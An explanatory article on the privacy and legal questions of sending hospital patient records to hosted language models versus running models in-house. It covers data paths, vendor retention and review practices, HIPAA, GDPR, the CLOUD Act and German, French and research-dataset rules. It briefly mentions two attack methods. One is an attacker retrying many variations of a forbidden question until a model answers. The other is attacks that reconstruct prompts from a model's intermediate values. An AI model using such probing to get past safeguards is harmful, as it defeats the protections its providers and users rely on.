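# Sending patient data to hosted language models, or running models on a hospital's own servers

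## What happens to a patient record sent to a hosted language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. Hospitals have begun to use these models to draft discharge summaries, turn recorded consultations into progress notes, assign billing codes, and extract diagnoses and drug doses from free-text notes into databases. They want to save time for doctors, who spend a substantial part of their day on documentation. Nakamura, Uchida and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare*, link the documentation burden to burnout and poorer care.

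All of this work needs the patient's record as input, and the strongest models run only on computers that belong to their developers or to large cloud companies. A model that runs this way is called a *hosted* model. The hospital's software sends it text and receives an answer over a network, through an interface called an API. A hospital that uses a hosted model therefore has to send the record out of the building. Whether the law allows this depends on the country and the contract.

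### Parameters, tokens and inference

A model consists mostly of numbers called parameters. Most of these are weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as the strength of the connections between the nodes of the network. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the parameters using examples. After training, the model turns inputs into outputs, a process called inference.

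Inference does not change a model's weights, so a letter about a patient does not become part of the model that processes it. Microsoft describes the models it hosts as stateless for this reason. The letter could enter the weights only if the company hosting the model kept a copy and later trained on it. OpenAI has not trained on data from its API since March 2023 unless the customer opts in. Most of the exposure therefore comes from copies of the letter and from the people and programs that can open them.

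Models process text as tokens, which are often whole short words and sometimes pieces of longer ones. A discharge letter of 800 English words is roughly 1,100 tokens. Software converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through the layers of the network, where a mechanism called attention weighs every token against the others. Nakamura and colleagues compare attention to a clinician who sees "fever" in a chart and looks for chills or a raised white-cell count. The model then produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the whole letter, so the machine must keep the entire letter in usable form until the answer is finished.

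The lists of numbers disguise the text very poorly. In *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran published attacks against the intermediate values that a model computes. With no masking in place, the attacks reconstructed more than 97.5% of the original tokens.

### From the record system to the provider's memory

Suppose a 71-year-old woman is going home after a week of treatment for heart failure, and her doctor wants to give her a plain-language version of the discharge letter to keep. The letter contains her name, date of birth, hospital number, diagnoses and new drug doses. The doctor presses a button in the record system to request the plain-language version.

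The record system, or an add-on from another vendor, copies the letter into a prompt, the text the model receives, along with instructions to rewrite it for a lay reader. The letter is still inside the hospital at this point, but the vendor or the hospital's own programmers could read it if the application logs its requests. A careless developer can also put patient details in the wrong part of the request. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, tells customers in its *Data protection* guidance for Amazon Bedrock, its hosted-model service, never to put confidential information into tags or "Name" fields, because these may be used for billing or diagnostic logs. Anthropic's *API and data retention* contains a similar warning about schemas, the templates that fix the format of an answer, because the company caches them separately from the prompt and gives them weaker protection. A patient's name typed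 into a schema would not have the safeguards that cover the letter.

The request then crosses the internet under TLS, the same encryption that protects online banking. A telecoms company or an eavesdropper on the line can see where the data is going and roughly how much of it there is, but can't read it. TLS only protects the request on its way to the provider, whose servers hold the key and must decrypt the request to process it. Sometimes a subcontractor decrypts it instead. For its US and European regional addresses, OpenAI uses Cloudflare, a network company, to end the encrypted connection within the chosen region, so Cloudflare's machines handle a readable request before the model receives it.

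In messaging apps with end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient hold keys, so the company relaying the messages cannot read them. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) holds that a remote AI service keeps data confidential by this standard only if no third party, including the model provider, handles the data unencrypted. An ordinary hosted model does not meet the standard because data-centre hardware "requires unencrypted access to the user's request", as Apple explains in *Private Cloud Compute*, its account of a cloud AI service for its own devices. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted throughout, but Huang and colleagues judge the overhead prohibitive for large models. Hardware-protected memory adds less overhead, though in the existing designs they review the provider can still see the model's answer.

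So the letter is readable in the provider's memory for some seconds. Other programs besides the model usually process it too. Microsoft, for example, runs classifiers over prompts and answers in real time to catch harmful content. Normally no person looks at the letter, and how easily an employee could do so depends on the company's internal controls. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a "zero operator access" design for the service, with stated exceptions for detecting misuse. Customers mostly have to take such descriptions on trust. Apple's engineers acknowledge that when a cloud AI service promises not to log certain data, outside researchers have generally had no way to check.

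### What can remain afterwards

The doctor receives her plain-language letter, and the connection closes. Whether the provider keeps any of the data depends on the model, the contract and, more than many buyers realise, which API feature the programmer used.

The prompt cache is the shortest-lived trace. Many requests begin with the same long instructions, and providers save the model's intermediate calculations for that opening so the model doesn't have to repeat them for the next request. OpenAI may keep these values, encrypted, for up to 24 hours on the machine that computed them. Anthropic keeps its equivalent in memory and deletes it soon after the cache expires. Neither cache contains the letter as text, but treating such a cache as anonymous would be unwise given how much Huang and colleagues could recover from intermediate values. Their design keeps the cache inside the protected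 machine.

Abuse-monitoring logs last longer. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts and answers. It keeps them longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Anthropic keeps no conversation content from its API by default, but it requires 30-day retention for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company retains this content because some misuse shows up only across many requests, as when an attacker submits hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden question until one succeeds.

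These logs are also where a person is most likely to read the letter. At Microsoft, reviewers can open a prompt if automatic systems have flagged it or if it is part of a suspicious pattern. The reviewers are authorised employees who open individual requests from secured workstations, and a manager must approve each period of access. For deployments in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are based there. Anthropic restricts review to a small approved group and records every access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. It may keep the text of conversations flagged by its systems for up to two years. A letter about heart failure is unlikely to be flagged, but one about an overdose, an assault or a child's injuries might be, and those are among the records that patients would least like a stranger to read.

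Customers also ask for storage, perhaps without noticing, when they use certain features. OpenAI's main endpoint for generating answers, the Responses API, stores responses for at least 30 days unless the programmer switches this off. Its Conversations feature, which lets a model continue an earlier exchange, keeps the exchange until someone deletes it. OpenAI also keeps uploaded files until someone deletes them. If the hospital rewrote a year's letters overnight through Anthropic's cheaper batch service, copies would remain for 29 days. Providers sell settings that shorten or remove several of these periods, but a setting may cover one feature and not another.

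Lastly, a model with access to tools may send details from the letter to other companies when it searches the web, looks up a drug database or calls another company's software. Whatever it sends falls under the other company's rules. OpenAI excludes live web search from the agreement it signs with US healthcare customers. A query containing a rare diagnosis, an age and a town could identify someone even without a name.

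### Who controls the hardware, the model and the logs

Some of this path disappears if the organisation runs the model itself, which requires a model it can obtain. Anybody can download an *open-weight* model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) lists what the download must include: the complete weights, the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. Open *source* is a stricter label that normally also covers training data and documentation, though Bengio and colleagues note that experts still dispute exactly what it requires.

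A *self-hosted* model is run by the organisation itself, on its own machines or on rented ones it controls. *On-premises* is a narrower term for models run on servers inside the organisation's own data centre and network. In practice, hospitals choose among five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Hardware | Model | Logs and stored text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot, on a clinician's personal account | Provider | Provider | Provider, under consumer terms; the hospital has no view of the account |
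| Provider's API under contract | Provider or its cloud supplier | Provider; the customer picks from the versions on offer | Provider, within the contract's limits; the hospital can log its own requests |
| Hosted model inside the hospital's cloud account | Cloud company | Usually the cloud company, which runs a copy supplied by the developer | Hospital controls stored conversations and files; the cloud company controls abuse-monitoring logs |
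| Open-weight model on rented machines | Cloud company owns the machines; the hospital runs the software on them | Hospital | Hospital for prompts and answers; cloud company for records of machine use |
| On-premises deployment | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital |

The third row causes the most confusion, because "in our own cloud account" suggests a private machine. The hospital controls its own account, but the models run on a service shared with other customers. On Bedrock, Amazon's staff operate the accounts that hold the models. The companies that made the models have no access to those accounts and, for most models, never receive customers' prompts. Microsoft likewise does not give OpenAI the prompts sent to the OpenAI models it hosts. In both cases, the cloud provider replaces the model's maker as the outside company that can read the prompts, and the provider often already holds the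 hospital's email or backups. Some hospitals will regard this as a real gain.

Even identifying that company can be hard. Customers can buy Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon's cloud in two ways. If they use Bedrock, Amazon is the data processor, the party that handles the data on the customer's behalf. Anthropic is the processor for the other option, Claude Platform on AWS. Google's cloud also sells one version of Claude that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages, and the company that manages the version is the data processor.

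A letter sent to some of the strongest Claude models through Bedrock may still reach Anthropic. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon shares prompts and answers from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with Anthropic, for retention of up to 30 days, and customers must turn on a sharing setting before they can use either model. But AWS states in its abuse-detection guidance, which also covers the newer Fable 5.1, that Amazon stores the retained text from the Fable models itself and does not pass it to the developer. A hospital that wants one of these models would have to confirm with Amazon which statement applies to its account.

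A doctor who pastes the letter into a chatbot from a personal account sends it along much the same technical path, but the hospital's contract does not cover it. Anthropic excludes its Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans from the arrangements it offers for US health data.

### A hospital and a research group

A hospital treating patients and a research group studying old records may face different constraints even when they want the same model for the same task.

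The hospital needs the complete letter. A summary for the patient's file must have the right name and doses and arrive while the patient is still on the ward, and a mistake can harm the patient. However, the hospital holds the record in its own right and can negotiate with a provider over what happens to it.

A research group usually holds somebody else's data, under an agreement it did not write. The best-known example is MIMIC, a family of datasets from the records of patients at a Boston hospital, with names and other identifiers removed. PhysioNet, the repository that distributes MIMIC, makes researchers sign a data-use agreement that forbids sharing the data with third parties, and it counts sending the data through an API as sharing. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) still suggested that researchers who wanted GPT models use Microsoft's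 Azure OpenAI service with human review switched off. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) endorses no service and strongly recommends local models. Under the 2025 guidance, cloud services remain possible if the researcher can verify that the provider does not keep the text, train on it or let anyone review it, but even "zero data retention" may fall short because of internal logging or caching.

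Records without names can be subject to a tighter rule than a named letter used in current care, because the research group cannot loosen its agreement by signing a good contract with a provider. Unlike the hospital, though, the researchers can run a job on old records slowly over a weekend on modest hardware, and no patient is harmed if it crashes.

### Capability, auditability and data governance

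Both kinds of user trade off capability, auditability and data governance. Capability is how well the model does the task. Auditability is how far the organisation can establish afterwards which version of the model produced an answer, from what input, and who saw it. Data governance covers who may hold the data, where, for how long and for what purpose.

*A review for navigating the trade-offs* (Sugihara, Milosavljevic and colleagues, 2026) compares open and proprietary models for extracting structured information from clinical text. Proprietary models did better at complex reasoning and at keeping to a strict output format, which matters when another hospital system has to read the result. Open models did better on auditability, local control and cost. Much of the evidence in the review's tables comes from models that are several generations old, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the direction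 of the differences is more informative than their size.

Retention terms can differ between models from the same provider. Anthropic can serve its older and smaller models without storing prompts, but it requires 30-day retention for its strongest models unless the customer qualifies for a special programme. A hospital that wants the best available answer may therefore have to let the provider keep a copy of the patient record for longer.

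It is harder to say which option is better for auditing. A customer of a hosted service can log every request it makes and can often keep using a dated version of a model until the provider retires it, but it cannot inspect the provider's machines. An organisation that runs its own model can inspect everything, but this helps only if someone does it. Nowak, Laß and colleagues built such a service at University Hospital Bonn. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) reports that the service's chat histories, prompts and server logs became a new store of patient data inside the hospital, and that the hospital's data protection officer set a 30-day limit on keeping the chats.

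## Checking whether the law lets the record leave

Neither American nor European law contains a general ban on sending patient records to another company's computers. Hospitals have used billing firms, transcription services and cloud storage for years, and the same rules apply to hosted language models. These rules mostly set conditions, such as a written contract and a documented risk assessment. Outright prohibitions are rarer. Some are in national or state law, and others are in agreements that researchers signed to get the data.

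### Whom HIPAA binds

The main American law is HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. The federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes the detailed rules under it, and its Office for Civil Rights enforces them. The Privacy Rule controls who may use and disclose protected health information (PHI), which is health information that identifies a patient or could do so. The Security Rule covers how electronic PHI must be protected.

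HIPAA binds only certain kinds of organisation, so whether it protects a letter depends on who holds it. HHS's *Covered Entities and Business Associates* lists three kinds of "covered entity": health care providers, health plans (insurers and public programmes such as Medicare), and clearinghouses, which convert billing data between formats. A provider counts only if it sends information electronically in certain standard transactions, such as insurance claims, which nearly all hospitals do. Everybody else is outside HIPAA unless they work for a covered entity. HIPAA does not protect a discharge letter that a patient pastes into a consumer chatbot, because the chatbot's owner is not handling the letter for a hospital.

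Companies that handle PHI for a covered entity are "business associates". HHS's *Business Associates* lists billing, claims processing and data analysis among the kinds of work that qualify. The legal definition, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, covers anyone who "creates, receives, maintains, or transmits" PHI for such work. A company that rewrites discharge letters for a hospital receives the PHI in them, so it is a business associate whether or not it has signed an agreement with the hospital.

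The hospital must sign a business associate agreement (BAA) with that company before it sends the first letter. HHS then allows cloud processing of PHI in any configuration, public or private. Without a BAA, the hospital breaks the rules by using the service, even if nobody misuses the data. HHS cites a settlement with an organisation that had stored the records of more than 3,000 people on a cloud server without a BAA.

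The duty also applies to the hospital's vendors. A company that sells software for turning consultations into notes is the hospital's business associate. If that company passes the recordings or transcripts to a hosted model, it needs its own BAA with whoever runs the model.

The provider may not know it is receiving PHI, for example when a doctor uses a personal account. HIPAA gives it a defence if it corrects the problem within 30 days of when it knew or should have known. It must then comply fully with the rules, return the data securely, or destroy it with the customer's agreement. The department's guidance on missing BAAs gives the hospital no equivalent defence, and the hospital has to treat the doctor's disclosure as its own.

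HHS says cloud providers generally don't qualify for HIPAA's "conduit" exemption, which lets the postal service and its electronic equivalents carry patient data without a BAA. Vendors and hospital staff sometimes argue that a particular service is exempt because the provider only passes data along, but a model that reads a letter and writes a new one does far more than carry it.

HHS treats a company that stores only encrypted PHI as a business associate even if it has no key, because encryption keeps unauthorized people from reading the data but doesn't protect against corrupted files, lost backups or an unlocked server room. The customer can take over some of the company's duties, such as checking who logs in, and the company need not report a breach if thieves take properly encrypted data without the key. These allowances do little for the provider of an ordinary hosted model, which has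 to decrypt the letter to process it.

A third argument relies on the exception for treatment. A hospital needs no BAA to send a chart to a specialist who will treat the patient, and the plain-language letter is arguably part of her treatment too. However, the exception covers disclosures to a health care provider, which an AI company is not.

### What the agreement fixes, and how much of the record may go

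A BAA must describe how the company may use the PHI, bar other uses except those the law requires, and oblige the company to apply appropriate safeguards. HHS lets a covered entity disclose PHI to a business associate only to help with the covered entity's own functions, so the company may not use the letters for its own purposes, apart from its proper management and administration. Training a general-purpose model on identifiable letters would be hard to fit within that limit. But a BAA can permit the company to de-identify the letters first, and HIPAA no longer restricts the use of data that meets its de-identification standard. Hospital lawyers should look for that permission, which is easy to miss in a long contract.

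If the hospital learns that the company has materially broken the agreement, the hospital must take reasonable steps to stop the violation and, if those fail, end the agreement where feasible. The company is also directly liable to the regulator for unauthorised uses, poor security and failure to report breaches.

Hospitals need to read service-level agreements alongside the BAA, because these agreements often set the terms for backup, retention and the return of data when the service ends. HHS expects the two to be consistent. For example, a service agreement that let a provider lock a hospital out of its own records could put the hospital in breach.

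The Privacy Rule then limits how much of the record a hospital may send. HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* generally requires reasonable steps to limit each use or disclosure to what the purpose needs. Business associates have the same duty, according to the regulation's text in J. J. Keller's *Uses and disclosures of protected health information*. This limit does not apply to disclosures to, or requests by, a health care provider for treatment, so a treating doctor may read the whole chart. Sending the chart to a model company doesn't fit the wording of that exception, so a cautious hospital will assume the limit applies.

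The minimum necessary standard is not hard to meet for the heart-failure letter. The model needs the diagnoses, doses and instructions, but not the hospital number or date of birth, and the record system can put the name back afterwards. The standard is harder to meet for tools that summarise an entire chart. HHS expects a hospital's policies to state explicitly where staff need the entire record and to justify that need. For routine disclosures, the hospital can set a standard protocol once instead of reviewing each request. If it is reasonable to do so, the hospital may also rely on a statement from a business associate's professional that the requested data are the minimum necessary, but a vendor has an interest in requesting more.

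GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in December 2026 that HHS had published a revision of the Privacy Rule on 19 November, effective 19 January 2027. HHS says the revision is meant to remove obstacles to coordinated care and to patients' access to their records. The proposal that led to it would have loosened the minimum-necessary rule for care coordination between providers and insurers. A hospital writing its policy this winter should therefore base it on the new text.

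### The risk analysis

Even with a signed BAA, the Security Rule requires both the hospital and the model company to make an "accurate and thorough assessment of the potential risks and vulnerabilities" to electronic PHI. HHS's *Guidance on Risk Analysis* prescribes no single method but requires certain steps. The organisation must identify where its PHI is stored and where it is sent. It must list the threats and weaknesses it can reasonably anticipate, and check which safeguards exist and whether staff have configured them properly. It then estimates how likely each combination of threat and weakness is, how much harm would follow, and the resulting level of risk. It must document all of this, along with a list of corrective actions.

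For a hosted model, finding where patient data is stored is the step of the risk analysis that takes the most effort, because copies of a letter can sit in the hospital's application logs, the provider's abuse-monitoring logs and files that a programmer uploaded and forgot. HHS sets no fixed interval for repeating the analysis, but it lists the introduction of new technology as a reason to do so. A hospital that relies on an analysis done before it bought the model has a gap that an investigator would quickly find.

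The analysis also determines some security choices. Under the current rule, some safeguards are "required" and others, including encryption of stored data, are "addressable". An organisation may decline an addressable safeguard only if it documents why that safeguard is not reasonable and appropriate, and adopts an equivalent measure where that is reasonable.

The hospital and the provider should also write down which security tasks each is responsible for. If the hospital agreed to control user log-ins and then left a shared password in place, the Office for Civil Rights would consider that when investigating either party. The provider is not responsible for failures that are solely the hospital's.

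Investigators look for missing risk analyses. The Office for Civil Rights began an enforcement initiative on risk analysis under President Biden, and Wilson Elser's *HHS OCR Risk Analysis Enforcement Initiative Continues Under New Administration* cites two settlements reached in February 2025 as a sign that it has continued under President Trump.

Under HIPAA, HHS allows patient data on servers abroad if there is a BAA. It expects the risk analysis to consider how difficult it is to enforce American privacy rules in that country and any heightened threat of hacking there.

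### The Security Rule revision that has not arrived

HHS proposed a much stricter Security Rule on 6 January 2025, and nearly two years later it is still a proposal. *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026) reports that the government's regulatory agenda has reclassified it as a "long-term action" and moved the projected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) adds that these dates are planning estimates and that the existing rule stays in force meanwhile.

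The proposal would abolish the "addressable" category, making every safeguard mandatory. Hospitals would have to update their risk analysis at least once a year, obtain yearly written verification that each business associate had deployed certain technical safeguards, and revise their BAAs.

*HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), from the EHR Association, a software vendors' group, objects that the proposal would require encryption to "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. The proposed duties are not law, but a hospital signing a contract that runs beyond 2027 could reasonably ask the provider now for the yearly verification, which is useful whether or not the proposal is adopted.

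### Stricter American rules

Some laws add to HIPAA's minimum requirements. The federal regulations in 42 CFR Part 2 protect the records of federally assisted programmes that present themselves as treating addiction. These programmes generally need the patient's written consent even for disclosures that HIPAA would allow without it. A revision that programmes had to follow from February 2026 lets one consent cover all future treatment, payment and operations. The records still cannot be used against the patient in legal proceedings unless the patient consents or a court orders it.

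A programme can disclose records to a service company without consent, but the company must acknowledge in writing that Part 2 binds it and promise to resist attempts to obtain the records, in court if necessary. A standard BAA may not include those terms, so a hospital with an addiction clinic has to check whether its contract for the model covers the clinic's letters and, if it does not, keep them out of the tool.

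States add their own rules, and where a state law protects privacy more strictly than HIPAA, the state law prevails. Several are directly relevant to hosted models:

- Texas defines "covered entity" far more broadly than HIPAA does, so that it reaches most organisations that come into possession of PHI. A law of 2025 also requires covered entities to keep electronic health records physically in the United States or its territories, including records that a cloud company stores for them.
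- Florida has, since 2023, required providers that use certified record systems to keep patient information in the continental United States, its territories or Canada.

Keeping a prompt on a server in Ireland could therefore be lawful for a hospital in Ohio but a problem for one in Houston. The hospital's lawyers would need to judge whether a 30-day log of prompts counts as a health record under these laws. The hospital can avoid that question by choosing a US processing region and checking that the retained copies stay there too.

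### The European Union: two legal grounds and a processor contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds nearly every organisation that handles personal data in the EU. It distinguishes the *controller*, which decides why and how to process the data, from the *processor*, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A hospital is the controller of its patients' records. The company running the model is a processor as long as it follows the hospital's instructions.

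The hospital needs a legal basis under Article 6, which is usually its public task or its treatment contract with the patient. Health data need a second ground, because Article 9 prohibits processing them unless an exception applies. The exception for medical diagnosis, care and the management of health services covers the discharge letter if someone bound by professional secrecy carries out the processing or is responsible for it. Scientific research has its own exception, which rests on EU or national law and requires safeguards.

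The hospital can also rely on explicit consent, but this is usually a poor choice for routine care because the patient can withdraw it at any time and may not feel free to refuse while in hospital. If the hospital has a sound legal ground for writing the letter, that ground ordinarily covers a processor that helps write it.

Article 28 sets the terms for that processor. The hospital may choose only one that offers sufficient guarantees, and the contract must bind it to:

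- act only on documented instructions, and keep its staff to confidentiality;
- secure the data, and help the hospital answer patients' requests and report breaches;
- engage sub-processors only with the hospital's authorisation, on the same terms;
- delete or return the data at the end;
- submit to audits.

A processor that decides for itself why to use data becomes a controller for that use and needs its own grounds under Articles 6 and 9. A provider that trained on patients' letters to improve a commercial model would become a controller for that training. Abuse monitoring is harder to classify, because the provider reads flagged letters partly to protect itself and partly as a service to customers. A hospital should find out whether the provider claims to do this monitoring as a processor or as a controller.

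Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment before any processing likely to bring a high risk to people, and it specifically includes large-scale processing of health data. The hospital must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to patients and the measures against them. If a high risk remains after those measures, the hospital must consult the data protection authority before it starts. A hospital group working in both Europe and America can't simply reuse one country's paperwork for the other, because an American risk analysis covers only the security of the data, while the European assessment must also justify using the data in this way at all.

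### Sending data out of Europe

Articles 44 to 49 of the GDPR restrict transfers to countries outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). European regulators also count remote access from outside the area as a transfer, so these articles can apply when an engineer in Seattle opens a log stored in Frankfurt.

The simplest route is Article 45, under which the European Commission declares that a country protects data adequately. It did so for the United States in July 2023 with the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which covers only American companies that have certified themselves to the US Department of Commerce. The framework replaced the Privacy Shield, which the EU's Court of Justice struck down in 2020 because of the reach of American surveillance law.

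Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the new framework, and the court dismissed his case in September 2025. It judged the framework by the facts of July 2023, so the ruling did not settle the effect of later events. One of these came in January 2025, when the Trump administration removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an American watchdog on which the Commission had partly relied, and left it without a quorum. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025. The framework remains a valid basis until that court annuls it or the Commission withdraws it, but a hospital should check the state of the appeal before signing anything that depends on the framework.

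Article 46 offers an alternative, mainly through standard contractual clauses, a text the Commission has approved and the parties may not weaken. The exporter must still assess whether the other country's law would make the clauses ineffective in practice. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board, the body of national regulators, considered a situation that bears directly on hosted models, in which a cloud provider needs to see the data in the clear and a foreign government has excessive powers to access it. The Board could not envisage any technical measure that would protect the data.

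The 2023 framework rests on the judgement that American surveillance powers are no longer excessive. If the Court of Justice rejected that judgement, the clauses would also be in legal doubt. Article 49 has exceptions for particular situations, including explicit consent, but regulators read them narrowly and they don't suit letters sent every day.

### The CLOUD Act and servers in Europe

Most large providers offer European regions, so a hospital can often avoid routine transfers, but it is harder to avoid American jurisdiction over the provider. The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018, requires communications and cloud companies subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data within their "possession, custody, or control" under a valid legal order, wherever the data are stored. This may well cover data on a Frankfurt server that belongs to a subsidiary of an American company.

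Article 48 of the GDPR, by contrast, lets a foreign court's order be enforced only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. A provider could therefore be unable to obey both laws. In June 2025, Microsoft France's legal director told a French Senate committee under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French agreement. He also said that this had not happened.

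Under the Act, American prosecutors still normally need a warrant to obtain the content of stored communications. A judge grants the warrant on probable cause of a crime, and the provider can contest it. Few criminal investigations would have a use for a letter about a patient's heart failure. The concern is stronger for some patients, such as a foreign official, a person under US sanctions, or someone whose treatment is lawful at home but a crime in an American state.

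German authorities disagreed about how much weight to give the possibility of American access in a case much like this one. Public hospital operators had invited bids for software to manage patients' discharge, and one bidder planned to use the European subsidiary of an American cloud company. In July 2022, a procurement tribunal in Baden-Württemberg held that the mere possibility of American access amounted to an unlawful transfer. The Higher Regional Court in Karlsruhe reversed the decision that September, holding that the hospitals could rely on the bidder's binding promise to process the data in Germany unless they had concrete reasons to doubt it.

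In January 2023, Germany's data protection authorities took the middle position that the risk of a foreign order is not itself a transfer but can mean that a processor lacks the "sufficient guarantees" required by Article 28. This seems the better reading, because the hospital then has to examine the provider's particular safeguards. It still leaves real doubt about hosted models, since an ordinary service does not offer the safeguard that would help most, a key held only by the hospital.

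In March 2021 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, refused to suspend the use of Doctolib, a booking service hosted by an Amazon subsidiary, for Covid vaccination appointments. It refused because a third party in France held the encryption key, the service deleted the data within three months, and the data did not include patients' medical reasons for being eligible. A discharge letter in a model's memory might meet the deletion condition, but it does not meet the other two.

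### What Germany and France add

Article 9 of the GDPR lets member states add conditions for health data, and several have. Germany's oldest is Section 203 of the penal code, which punishes doctors who reveal patients' secrets with up to a year in prison or a fine. Since a 2017 reform, doctors may disclose secrets to outsiders who assist in their work, including IT companies, as far as the assistance requires. Doctors must make sure these outsiders are bound to secrecy, and can commit an offence if they are not and one of them reveals a secret. Hospitals therefore add a secrecy undertaking to the processor contract, and the provider has to extend it to its subcontractors.

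The stricter rule for hosted models is section 393 of the fifth book of the German social code, which dates from 2024. Health insurers, and the hospitals and practices that treat their members, may process health data in a cloud service only in Germany, in another EU country or one treated as equivalent, or in a country with an adequacy decision. The body processing the data must also have an establishment in Germany.

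The service also needs a current attestation under C5, a catalogue of security criteria from Germany's federal cybersecurity office. Since July 2025 it must be a "Type 2" attestation, in which an auditor examines whether the controls worked over a period of months. A Type 1 report covers only their design at one date. Attestations list the services they cover, so a cloud company can hold one that doesn't cover its newest model service.

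Section 393 allows processing abroad under an adequacy decision but does not mention standard contractual clauses. If the Court of Justice annulled the Data Privacy Framework, a German hospital could not use those clauses to keep sending its letters to a data centre in Virginia. Germany's states also have their own hospital laws, some of which set further conditions on outside processing.

Under article L.1111-8 of France's public health code, a company that hosts health data on behalf of those who collected them must hold a certificate known as HDS, for *hébergeur de données de santé*. A revised standard, with a transition that ran to May 2026, requires certified hosts to store the data within the EEA and to tell customers about exposure to foreign law. A hospital that hosts only its own patients' data does not need the certificate. A model service that retains prompts appears to count as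 a host. It is less clear whether a service that stores nothing after answering does, but most French hospitals will want the certificate anyway.

Hospitals often describe these conditions as a ban. *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026), a study at Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland, which is outside the EU, considered only models the hospital could run itself, citing "regulatory restrictions" on external APIs and cloud services for patient data. Elsewhere it attributes the barrier to ethical commitments and internal policies as well as regulation. In Bonn, Nowak and colleagues write that hospitals in many countries do not permit external language models for clinical data, which describes the hospitals' own decisions. Such decisions can be sensible, but a management board should know whether the law forbids the transfer or the hospital has chosen to refuse it, because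 the board can change the hospital's decision.

Local processing does not remove the legal work either. The Bonn team needed approval from the hospital's board, and its data protection officer wanted an assessment of the system's design and data flows. The information security officer carried out a live audit. The works council, which represents employees, agreed on condition that use stayed voluntary and that nobody collected usage statistics to monitor staff. Even if German hospitals had no privacy law, the team would have needed every approval except the data protection officer's, because a hospital still has to fund the server, secure it and settle terms with its staff.

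### Research datasets

Under HIPAA, a US hospital can release records to a researcher if the patients authorise the disclosure or an ethics or privacy board waives authorisation. The hospital can also release a "limited data set", without names and other direct identifiers, under a data-use agreement. This contract sets out what the recipient may do with the data, forbids attempts to identify or contact the patients, and extends the same restrictions to anyone the recipient passes the data to. HHS does not regard a researcher who receives data in these ways as a business associate, so the hospital and the researcher do not need a BAA.

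HIPAA does not cover fully de-identified data, so a contract may be the only thing that restricts them. MIMIC is an example. PhysioNet grants access to individuals, so colleagues must apply separately. Each researcher completes training in research with human data, goes through a credentialing check and signs the agreement. The signatory promises not to share access, not to try to identify patients, to keep the data secure, and to report any identifying detail that the de-identification missed.

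The agreement also covers hosted models, and under PhysioNet's exception for cloud services the researcher must verify that a service qualifies. A university's contract may rule out training on prompts but still allow human review of flagged ones, which PhysioNet does not accept. A researcher who gets this wrong will probably lose access, which is serious for someone halfway through a doctorate that relies on MIMIC.

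### One letter, three senders

Suppose three people want a hosted model to rewrite a discharge letter about heart failure. One works at a hospital in Ohio and another at a hospital in Cologne, and each has a patient's full letter. The third is a researcher with a similar letter from MIMIC, in which three underscores replace each identifier, including the name.

| Sender | Forbidden | Permitted, if these are in place |
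|---|---|---|
| Hospital in Ohio | Sending the letter without a BAA; letting the provider use it for purposes outside the BAA | BAA with the company that runs the model; updated risk analysis; a protocol limiting what the prompt contains; Part 2 terms for letters from an addiction programme |
| Hospital in Cologne | Using a cloud service without a current C5 Type 2 attestation; processing in a country with no adequacy decision | Grounds under Articles 6 and 9; processor contract; impact assessment; secrecy undertaking; a valid basis for any access from outside the EEA |
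| MIMIC researcher | Sending the letter to a service that keeps, reviews or trains on it; sharing it with uncredentialed colleagues; trying to identify the patient | A local model on a secured machine; or a cloud service whose handling of the text the researcher has verified |

In Ohio the work is mostly paperwork, which a hospital can finish in weeks if the provider will sign a business associate agreement (BAA). The compliance officer first has to find out which company runs the model, because the BAA must be with that company. The patient does not have to consent, since HIPAA lets a hospital use business associates for treatment and its own operations. If the software removes the patient's name and hospital number before sending the letter and restores them afterwards, the hospital has also dealt with most of the minimum-necessary question.

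The hospital in Cologne can use the same American company if the company offers the model in a European region. It should check for the attestation first, because negotiation can't make up for a missing one. The impact assessment comes next. It should address the CLOUD Act openly by stating which legal entity runs the service, who can open the logs and from where, and what the provider has promised to do when it receives a foreign order. If American staff can read flagged prompts, the hospital is relying on the Data Privacy Framework for those prompts even though the servers are in Germany. The law lets the hospital decide by type of record, so it could use the service for heart-failure letters and keep psychiatric ones on its own machines.

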